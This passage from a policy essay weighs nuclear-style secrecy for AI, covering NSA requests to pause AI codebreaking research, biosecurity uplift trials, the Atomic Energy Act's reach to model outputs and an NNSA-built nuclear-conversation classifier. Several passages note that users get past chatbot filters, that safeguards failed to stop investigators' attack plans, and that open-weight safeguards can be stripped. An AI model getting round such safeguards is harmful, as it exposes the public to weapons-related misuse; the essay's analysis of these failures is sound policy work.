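The statement does not mention a pause in research, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that the companies had reservations about a pause.

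### What anonymous sources say

The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also named Google. Its two anonymous sources said that Google's cryptography research had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

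These accounts agree that the government requested a pause, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He also writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with their joint statement, because a code can have a weakness and still be hard to break.

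Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering three lasting restrictions and had shared them with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI codebreaking.
- Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI.

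Reuters could not determine whether the government plans to make these rules mandatory, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, which confirms that the companies are already doing something like the third item but does not mention the other two.

People have also speculated widely about what the companies found, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that someone had broken P-256, a standard used across much of the internet. Cryptographers may call a system broken when they find a shortcut that is still too slow to use, so this does not mean that anyone can read P-256 traffic. Another expert, Filippo Valsorda, had reached a similar conclusion by studying which systems the NSA wanted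 people to replace. Officials cannot easily tell people how to protect themselves without hinting at the danger. The government had the same difficulty in the *Progressive* case, when its witnesses' warnings confirmed that Morland was broadly right.

### How close the proposals come to nuclear law

If the NSA imposed the reported rules, they would involve security clearances, as the Atomic Energy Act does, but would go further in some ways. Most companies with Restricted Data permits wanted access to secrets the government already held, whereas AI researchers could need clearances to work on their own employers' discoveries. The rules would be more like those for the gas centrifuge firms of the 1960s, whose permit conditions also covered their own research.

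If the first-look rule were compulsory, it would also go beyond nuclear law, which does not require private researchers to submit their work for review. But nothing in the reports suggests that cryptographic findings would become secret automatically. The NSA would apparently still have to review each finding and decide what to do.

Clearances could cause particular trouble for foreign researchers. One of the Reuters sources said some non-American cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work once it was classified. US AI companies employ experts from around the world, so they would have to ask for exemptions or give the most important research to Americans.

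The NSA is in a stronger position now than in 1978, even without a new law. Inman had to persuade academics at many universities, most of whom wanted nothing from his agency. Today a few companies hold the most capable models, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could force one of them to withdraw its products overnight. VandeHei writes that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but thinks it may be smart, proactive governance. Outsiders will find that hard to judge, because he names neither his sources nor the models.

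### Restricting the shield and restricting the attack

The export rules that the government relaxed in 2000 restricted defensive tools such as PGP. The reported rules would restrict knowledge of how to break encryption, which is more like a bomb design because someone could use it to harm others, by reading their messages or forging their signatures. The main civil-liberties complaint of the 1990s, that controls left ordinary people less secure, is therefore much weaker against a rule that keeps a working attack secret.

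But codebreaking has a defensive use that bomb design lacks. Cryptographers trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it. The attack on HAWK was useful because it came before anyone depended on the system. A pause on AI codebreaking would delay useful discoveries like that one as well as dangerous ones, and a clearance rule might keep such findings from the people who design new codes.

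Defenders can also make an attack much less useful by replacing the code, although this does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. To do this well, they need to know which systems are most at risk. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued a statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian fears that people working from rumours will take important systems offline by rushing the replacement.

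Withholding a particular attack method is easier to justify than stopping research. Withholding slows down anyone who would have copied the attack, while the people who found it can still help with the defence. Stopping research keeps American companies from learning about the next weakness but doesn't prevent others from finding it.

### Altman's argument and Soghoian's

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that it was right for the government to decide how companies do codebreaking research and who sees the results. According to Geo News, he called such research a "huge national security issue" and encryption a bit of a special case, because the government has such a strong interest in it.

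Altman's argument is plausible for working attacks, since governments, banks and hospitals depend on the same few encryption systems. But it justifies a government role by the strength of the government's interest, and the NSA has an interest in breaking codes as well as protecting them. If encryption is a special case, the argument offers little support for restricting AI research in other fields.

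Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The discoveries are good evidence for this, because two companies found weaknesses separately and a third with a similar model could probably find some too. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. The gap may be wider for the most difficult attacks, as it was when British and American evaluators tested models' hacking skills in July.

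However, even a lead of a few months would give defenders time to replace the most important systems, so the government does not need a permanent monopoly. Soghoian's objection is stronger against a long pause, which would use up the lead without producing any new warnings. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would at least leave less new work to steal.

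A first-look rule would also require people to trust the NSA. When the agency learns of a weakness, it can warn the public or keep quiet and use it to spy. The government has a formal process for making that choice about ordinary software flaws, but Soghoian argues that it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the companies found. Nobody without access to classified information can answer this, but Inman's claim in 1980 that the government was years ahead of public researchers makes the question reasonable.

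This time the NSA did warn the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected. That is some evidence of good faith. But at least two companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the agency could not have counted on keeping them secret. Under a first-look rule with security clearances, it would have much more control over who else knew.

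## Why do supporters of AI controls prefer the nuclear and biological precedents?

A person can think the government was wrong to restrict encryption and still want it to restrict frontier AI. The argument for holding both views goes roughly like this:

1. Someone could use a sufficiently capable AI model to kill a very large number of people.
2. If everyone can use such a model, attackers gain more than defenders.
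3. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back.
4. So it may be right to restrict the release of such models, although it was wrong to restrict encryption.

The conclusion also depends on restrictions working, and on their costing less than the harm they prevent.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, expect companies to release highly capable models openly if governments leave the industry alone. They think such models would "drastically increase large-scale risks from malicious actors", for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. One alternative to restricting AI is to let it spread and invest heavily in defences, an approach called defensive acceleration. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because some technologies, including biological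 weapons, look "much easier to weaponize than to defend against".

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, 2025) says that published weights come with "no undo button". It adds that licence terms are a poor substitute for control. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's open models even though the licence forbade it. Well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it.

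Encryption software can't be recalled after its release either, as PGP showed. Irreversibility makes a harmful release worse, but it also protects a beneficial one, because no later government can withdraw the tool. The case for treating AI differently from encryption therefore depends on the claims about mass deaths and about attackers and defenders.

### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

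Biological weapons are the usual example of how a few people might use AI to kill millions. To measure how much AI helps, researchers can give one group an AI model and the internet, and another group only the internet, then compare the results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes two early studies of this kind, by OpenAI and by the research organisation RAND. Neither found a statistically significant benefit, but both used models that are now years out of date.

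More recent models help a great deal with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems, some about troubleshooting virus experiments. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four question sets where the researchers could compare the two groups.

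The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The results on written and multiple-choice questions also came from ten novices, who took turns working with and without AI. However, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so people more skilled at using AI might gain more.

Laboratory work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Half the participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The others had only the internet.

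Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, against 55 per cent) and tended to get further through each procedure. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So AI may have helped modestly or not at all. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

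So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some people took the result as proof that biology depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill learned by doing and hard to pass on in writing. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the records and found another cause. In one task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the laboratory work look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the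 laboratory work may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than 21 per cent.

That figure is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been better in the laboratory. The correction still matters for policy because part of the problem was bad advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If tacit knowledge had been the only obstacle, better models might not have helped much.

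In a much larger study of planning, a team led by Amazon tested a model before its release (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). They asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either the model or ordinary internet search. In the biological scenario, a lone attacker with $7,500 wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

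Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of the scale and by more than chance would explain, both for people writing a new plan and for people improving an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The standard was demanding, so a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted. On the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the AI-assisted biological plans had a 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties. A radiological weapon cannot spread from person to person, so an attack with one is not the sort of catastrophe supporters usually have in mind.

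None of the three studies tested what a trained biologist could do with AI. Nobody carried out the plans in the Amazon study. Hong's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so they did not have to set one up or obtain materials without attracting attention. The models in both biology trials are more than a year old.

There are some signs that the danger has grown since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biology research, as the physician Céline Gounder describes in *Anthropic report* (2026). These scientists had training that the novices in the trials lacked, though their research was not necessarily weapons research.

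Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to reduce biological risks. The 2025 trial partly supports them, since more than half the novices learned to grow cells even without AI. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, which is evidence against the idea that inexperience hardly matters.

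Even a modest increase in an attacker's chance of success could matter if the harm is big enough. Suppose that 100 people a year try to start a pandemic, that each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by 1.4. The expected number of pandemics rises from 0.01 to 0.014 a year. If each pandemic would kill a million people, AI adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. But if the chance without AI is one in a million, AI adds only 40.

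These numbers are invented. The trials provide some evidence about the multiplier but almost none about how many people would try or how likely they would be to succeed. Judge Warren had much the same problem in the *Progressive* case. The trials have so far neither confirmed nor ruled out the serious possibility that AI could help someone kill very many people.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

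Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, analysed when publishing research helps people misuse a technology and when it helps others protect against misuse. The answer depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had taken their ideas about openness from computer security, where experts have long debated whether to publish flaws in software. Publishing a flaw often helps defenders, because the software's maker can fix it and send the fix to every user. They warn that this "cannot be assumed for AI research".

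Defences against a biological threat cannot be updated as quickly as software. A new vaccine takes months at best, and billions of people might need it. For this reason, the scientists who withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013 promised to publish it once a treatment existed. The risk of publication also depends on who could make the same discovery independently. Publishing a way to make a virus spread more easily would not help a government weapons programme much, because it might work this out for itself, but a small terrorist group probably could not do so alone.

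A published paper about a software flaw helps people who understand it attack or repair one program. A released model can search for new flaws in any program its user chooses and explain the results to someone who would not have understood the paper. Releasing a model therefore increases the number of capable attackers, but also the number of people who can defend themselves.

The balance therefore varies by subject. In software, AI has already helped defenders fix flaws before anyone could exploit them, as Google's agent did with SQLite. Wide access may do more good than harm there, at least where people install fixes promptly. In biology, AI could help scientists develop vaccines, but vaccines need approval and manufacturing, and an attacker would not have to wait for either. The claim that wide access favours attackers is plausible for biology and doubtful for much of software. The same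 model may be good at both, which makes rules harder to write.

### A technology with many uses

Hardly anyone has a peaceful use for the design of a hydrogen bomb, so the public loses little when governments keep it secret. People use the same AI model to write software, study, translate and, very occasionally, plan a crime. If a government withholds the model to stop the crime, everyone else loses it too. This is probably the best reason to doubt the nuclear comparison. It also applies to the biological one, because an agency can refuse to fund one experiment without stopping the rest of microbiology.

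Özcan and colleagues favour limits on open weights but acknowledge that openness has benefits. The code-sharing site GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and more of the contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America. One econometric study estimated that open-source software contributes about 2.2 per cent of national income worldwide in the long run. But that estimate covers ordinary software, and there is little direct evidence of the value of open frontier models.

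The objection is weaker for models that a company hosts itself, because the company can refuse dangerous requests and still answer the rest. When Gupta's team found that their model helped people plan radiological attacks, they trained it to resist such requests and updated its filters, and in a repeat test it no longer crossed the threshold. Safeguards are not always this effective. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models that had safeguards.

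Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the developer has to either release nearly everything the model can do or not release it at all. Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, but they may not know in advance everything a capable model could work out.

Supporters can reduce the burden of controls by restricting only the most capable models. In mid-2025, some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were about 400 times the size of others. Such a rule would not affect the small ones at first, but it would have to cover more of them over time if developers learned to build dangerous capabilities into them.

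Another objection is that frontier AI, unlike early nuclear technology, belongs to private companies. Companies that lose sales because of controls will probably resist them, as the computer industry resisted encryption controls. The government also depends on the companies for information. Amazon, for example, helped write the standard by which it judged its own model, although outside specialists took part and the experts scored the plans blind. But private ownership makes some controls easier. A rule against publishing weights would change little for the American companies that already keep theirs secret.

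AI also has no exact equivalent of fissile material, since chips are only a partial chokepoint. But biological attacks require other physical inputs that can be controlled. An attacker with excellent advice from AI would still need DNA, cells and equipment. Hong and colleagues supplied all of these to their participants, so their trial did not test how well controls on materials would work.

This suggests controlling biological materials instead of AI models. Doing so would leave AI's benign uses unrestricted and would help even against people who learned biology without AI. But the new American rules on screening DNA orders cover only federally funded buyers. Controls on biological materials also cannot stop someone from using AI to break into computers, so a government worried about both dangers would need other measures as well.

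### Andreessen's account of his meetings with officials

The best-known story about using nuclear-style secrecy on AI comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who strongly opposed the idea. In December 2024, he told the journalist Bari Weiss on a Free Press podcast about meetings he had attended that May with Biden administration officials. He recalled telling them that they could not restrict mathematics that people already knew. By his account, they replied that during the Cold War the government had classified entire areas of physics and removed them from open research, and that it would do the same to the mathematics behind AI if necessary.

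Andreessen found the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He left believing that the officials wanted the government to control AI, and he said the meetings were a key reason he endorsed Donald Trump.

This story warrants caution because it rests on one man's memory of a private conversation. He had strong views on the subject and had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump. Sam Altman has disputed his description of the administration's meetings on AI, as TechCrunch also reported. No official who was present is known to have confirmed the remark about physics.

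The story spread again in March 2026, when David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied "True" to a clip of Andreessen. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that his post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks had not served in the Biden administration, so his agreement adds little evidence about what its officials said.

If officials did make the remark, they exaggerated the history. The Atomic Energy Act did not cover physics in general, and the government had declassified all of mathematics by 1948. The closest example of a subject disappearing from open research is probably the gas centrifuge, but European researchers continued to work on it.

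The Biden administration's published policies were also much milder than the threat. NTIA did not recommend restricting open weights in 2024, and the export rule of January 2025 did not restrict research. The story is therefore better evidence that some officials may have considered nuclear-style secrecy than that the administration planned it.

### Bomb design or pathogen research?

Supporters of restrictions disagree about which precedent to follow, partly because they fear different things. Barnett and Scher worry about terrorists, but their main fear is that people will lose control of AI systems far more capable than humans. On that view, anyone who builds such a system endangers everyone, even with good intentions. That would justify keeping the methods from spreading, as governments have tried to do with bomb designs. The draft treaty on superintelligence that cites the Atomic Energy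 Act of 1946 would restrict some research for this reason.

Supporters of the nuclear comparison can draw opposite lessons from it. One is that the United States should run a secret national project, as it did in the Second World War. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse under this option as low, since few people would have access, but the risks of war and of losing control as high. They prefer an international agreement to halt frontier development, which has more in common with arms control than with wartime secrecy.

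Other proposals are closer to the oversight of pathogen research than to born secrecy, which presumes that nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it is created. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights if there was credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and would set stricter conditions for more capable models. As in a review of a virus experiment, someone would have to consider what a particular project might lead to. Hong and colleagues also want policy to change as new trials show what AI can help people do.

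Gounder sees gaps in AI safety rules, DNA screening and the federal rules for risky research. This approach treats AI as one part of the biological problem, so it offers little to someone whose main concern is hacking or loss of control. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend drawing on a broad set of neighbouring fields and then designing policy for AI's own problems.

The choice of precedent also affects whom the government can compel to comply. Funding conditions like those in biology would put little pressure on the largest AI companies, so supporters who prefer the biological model would need some other penalty.

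## Does nuclear secrecy law already reach AI models?

The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for AI, so nobody needs a precedent to apply it to nuclear weapons information that a model produces. A model that explains how to build a hydrogen bomb may already be producing Restricted Data. Whether the law should treat AI research itself like bomb design is a separate question, and doing so would require a new statute or a treaty.

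### The argument that the Act applies

The Act covers weapons information no matter who produces it, so Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, think it makes little difference if a machine wrote it. They see a high chance that a model's giving bomb instructions would count as communicating Restricted Data, even if the model compiled them only from public sources. The government made the same argument about compiling public information in its case against *The Progressive*. Zhang and Henderson also say that the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to find out what its model produces.

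Whether nuclear secrecy law covers a model's weights may depend on who controls them. If the weights are published and anyone can extract nuclear secrets from them, the whole model may count as secret from the moment it learned those secrets, or perhaps only the weights that hold them. If a company keeps the weights private and can stop the model from revealing secrets, perhaps only the outputs count as secret.

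The secret weights would be hard to separate from the rest of the model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that methods for making a model unlearn a skill are not yet robust. A developer that found secrets in its weights might have to withhold the entire model.

The Act's main offence requires at least "reason to believe" that someone will put the data to harmful use. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that AI was "substantially closer" than a year earlier to posing real risks in fields that included nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the government could use such warnings against a developer, as evidence of what it knew. They also note that Judge Warren seemed to infer the editors' state of mind from the danger of the article.

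This is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on the least convincing part of Warren's opinion, and a general warning about AI is not the same as reason to expect harm from a particular answer. If courts accepted this argument, companies that studied the risks and published their findings would face more legal risk than companies that did neither.

### Three cases

A user might get past a hosted chatbot's filters and get it to describe part of a hydrogen bomb. That description is Restricted Data if it concerns weapons design and the government has not released the information. Accuracy is not part of the definition, so an incorrect description might also count.

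Someone must also have communicated the information. A chatbot cannot commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to charge the company whose servers sent the answer, although none of its employees knew what the answer said. A filter that usually works would be good evidence that the company was trying to prevent harm. A criminal case therefore looks weak. A court order would be easier to get than a conviction, because officials could first warn the company about the answers and then argue that it had reason to expect harm if it kept supplying them. The company could comply by blocking those answers and leaving the rest of the service running.

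But filters often fail. Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The companies did not necessarily break the Act, since a viable attack plan need not contain nuclear secrets. Still, these failures make it harder to argue that a filter keeps a hosted model within the law.

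A developer that publishes open weights gives whatever they contain to everyone, including foreign governments, and users can remove any safeguards. Publication makes communication easier to prove, but the developer's knowledge may be harder to prove because companies cannot check a model against secrets they are not allowed to see, and the Act's access permits never cover weapons design. The government could ask a judge to stop a release, but only if it learned of the problem in time. The Act does not require private developers to submit their models for review.

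Many large models have probably learned from Morland's article or from discussions of it. Information stays in the Restricted Data category even if a magazine prints it, so if the government never released some of the article's details, the Act might literally cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson accept that some models may already have been "born secret". Officials would gain little by enforcing this reading, since anyone can still find the article.

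The hardest case is an **AI agent**, a model that can search, calculate and use other software on its own. Suppose a physics student asks one to review published work on fusion, and it works out a weapons principle that no single paper states. The result could be Restricted Data as soon as the agent writes it down, even if neither the student nor the developer realises. The student has committed no crime by possessing it, and it is doubtful that the developer has communicated anything, especially if the agent ran on the student's own computer.

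If the student then posts the result online, the case becomes much more like Morland's. It also resembles the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who used only public information to design an atomic bomb on paper in 1976. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work.

Agents also bear on the dispute between Bethe and Kidder. Scientists in the countries that worried Bethe might miss the H-bomb idea in published articles, but a capable agent could find it for them. That is a reason to restrict such agents. If many people have them, though, keeping the idea secret becomes close to impossible. Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments might then do better to concentrate on later steps than on information. For a nuclear weapon, those steps include obtaining the fissile material.

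No known court decision applies the Act to an AI model, so these conclusions rest on the statute's wording and one district judge's opinion. Prosecutors may be reluctant to test them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain that a public trial can reveal more secrets, and that prosecutors often bring espionage charges even when the Atomic Energy Act applies. Prosecutors did this with Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008 for giving Israel documents that included nuclear weapons data.

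The Act could also preempt some state laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made AI developers liable for certain disasters, including mass casualties from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may leave states no room to regulate nuclear information. That would not affect state rules on chemical or biological weapons, which the Act does not cover.

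### Testing models without sharing secrets

A private company cannot easily tell whether its model can reveal nuclear secrets, because its staff, unlike the government, do not know the right answers. According to the Department of Energy's *AI*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, leads federal testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes an NNSA official calling such testing a "national security imperative".

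Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the company's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) from April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could legally see it.

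Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To protect users' privacy, it tested the classifier on invented conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop, based on examples from NNSA. NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right, and Anthropic used its comments to improve the system. Anthropic did not need to know the secret information itself, because the classifier only has to recognise a dangerous line of questioning.

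In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall. Every error was therefore a missed weapons conversation, so weapons conversations made up about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were about 300 conversations in total, only about 80 were harmless. Flagging none of those 80 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4 per cent.

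That matters because dangerous conversations are very rare in real use. If 100,000 people had harmless conversations about nuclear topics and ten people asked for help with a bomb, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten real ones. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. So it seems useful as a first check, but the 96 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often its alarms would be right.

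Anthropic planned to share the approach with other leading companies through an industry group. The approach would not help much with open-weight models, because the classifier is separate from the model and anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

The testing depends on cooperation between companies and the government, which became harder in 2026. On 27 February the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety dispute*). The Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear what this meant for the nuclear testing.

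NNSA also could not evaluate models quickly for nuclear threats because its computing infrastructure was limited, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund, which pays for upgrades to government systems, is giving NNSA $28.4 million for three projects that began in December 2025. Only one is about AI testing and development, while the others concern wildfires and radiological emergencies.

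NNSA has also asked AI companies and universities for ideas on developing AI in classified environments, with replies due in January 2026. A model that the government trained on its own weapons secrets would be a much easier legal case than a commercial chatbot, because the training data would already be secret and everyone involved would have agreed to keep it that way.

Other agencies began testing commercial models more widely in 2026. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that leading companies agreed to let a new multi-agency task force assess their models for national-security risks before release. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme and wanted access to all AI models. Semafor reports that the White House asked leading companies to submit their most powerful models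 30 days before release, but did not plan to publish details of the process. The process concerns hacking, so it is not evidence that testing for nuclear risks has increased.

The White House had no specific legal authority to block an Anthropic release when it intervened in 2026, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, explicitly lets the government ask a judge to stop a disclosure of nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson want officials to publish clear thresholds for using the Act. They think private conversations may work for a few large companies, but not for the smaller ones that will eventually build equally capable models. A public threshold would have to be vague enough not to reveal the secret.

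### Proposals to classify AI research

Most AI research contains no nuclear information, so the Act does not restrict it. Mark and Scher consider how a new law could restrict it. They compare advanced chips to fissile material and algorithmic insights to nuclear science. One set of rules would require companies to show that a model was safe before releasing it. Another would let the government classify dangerous research, which scientists could publish only after officials declassified it.

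The classification scheme would cover university and company research, but Mark and Scher do not say exactly which topics. They also leave unclear whether findings would be secret automatically or only after an official decision. They cite the born-secret rule as a precedent, but elsewhere describe agencies choosing what to classify. The difference matters to researchers because under an automatic rule they would have to judge for themselves whether a new result was secret.

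Mark and Scher think Congress would have to choose an agency and give it clear powers, because courts now expect agencies to have explicit authority for rules of great economic importance. They doubt that the Defense Production Act, on which the Biden administration based some AI rules, would be enough. That law mainly helps the government obtain scarce supplies rather than restrict information.

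Mark and Scher also worry that the agency would be too slow. A major federal rule can need up to 90 days of White House review, up to 60 days of public comment (sometimes more), and then another 90 days of review. That adds up to about eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. AI methods could change considerably in that time, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of the usual process. The exemption would make the rules more current but give researchers less chance to point out that a definition covers harmless work.

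The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more specific. It would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
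- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

An international technical body would divide the restricted research into two groups. Scientists could continue "controlled" research under monitoring, but nobody could do "prohibited" research or fund, teach or publish it. The body's director could change the boundaries immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto. A topic could leave the restricted category in the same way. The proposal suggests lifting the restrictions altogether only after AI safety researchers have had years of success, among other conditions.

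The treaty also bans the largest training runs, those above 10^24 computational operations, and requires countries to report those above 10^22. The stated reason for restricting research as well is that these limits would not last if research continued. By one cited estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), so a developer could train it without reporting it. This is a strong argument for restricting research if the aim is to halt AI progress for decades, but a much weaker one if the aim is only to delay dangerous models for a year or two.

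The treaty would go well beyond its nuclear precedent, because the Atomic Energy Act made weapons research secret but the government continued it in its own laboratories. The treaty would stop some AI research everywhere, including in government. The 1954 Act can also support the opposite policy. The National Interest (2025) concludes from it that the United States needs clear central rules that encourage commercial development.

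### A field that is hard to close

Unlike nuclear research in 1946, AI research takes place mostly outside government, in private firms and universities in many countries. The treaty proposal estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

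Restrictions would be easiest to apply to the leading companies, because they already hide many of their methods from competitors. Universities would have to change more. Their researchers normally publish results and often share code as they work, and many are foreign nationals. Professors would also need to know which results were secret, which is fairly clear for a bomb design but much less clear for a better way to train a model. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, began as a method for machine translation. It cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about a factor of seven, according to an estimate cited in the treaty proposal. A rule that allowed research on particular uses, such as translation, might have allowed the transformer too.

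A law in one country would have limited effect. The treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The American halt to private centrifuge research in the 1960s had the same weakness. As with codebreaking, a six-month lead could help defenders prepare for a known danger, but it would do little for someone who thinks making AI safe will take decades.

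Even a treaty would be hard to enforce. Scher cites a finding that developers produced around half of the new methods in two leading models using less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. The draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 such chips without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret group might need a bigger computer to learn which of its ideas still worked. Inspectors could check training runs on large, monitored computers for unfamiliar methods.

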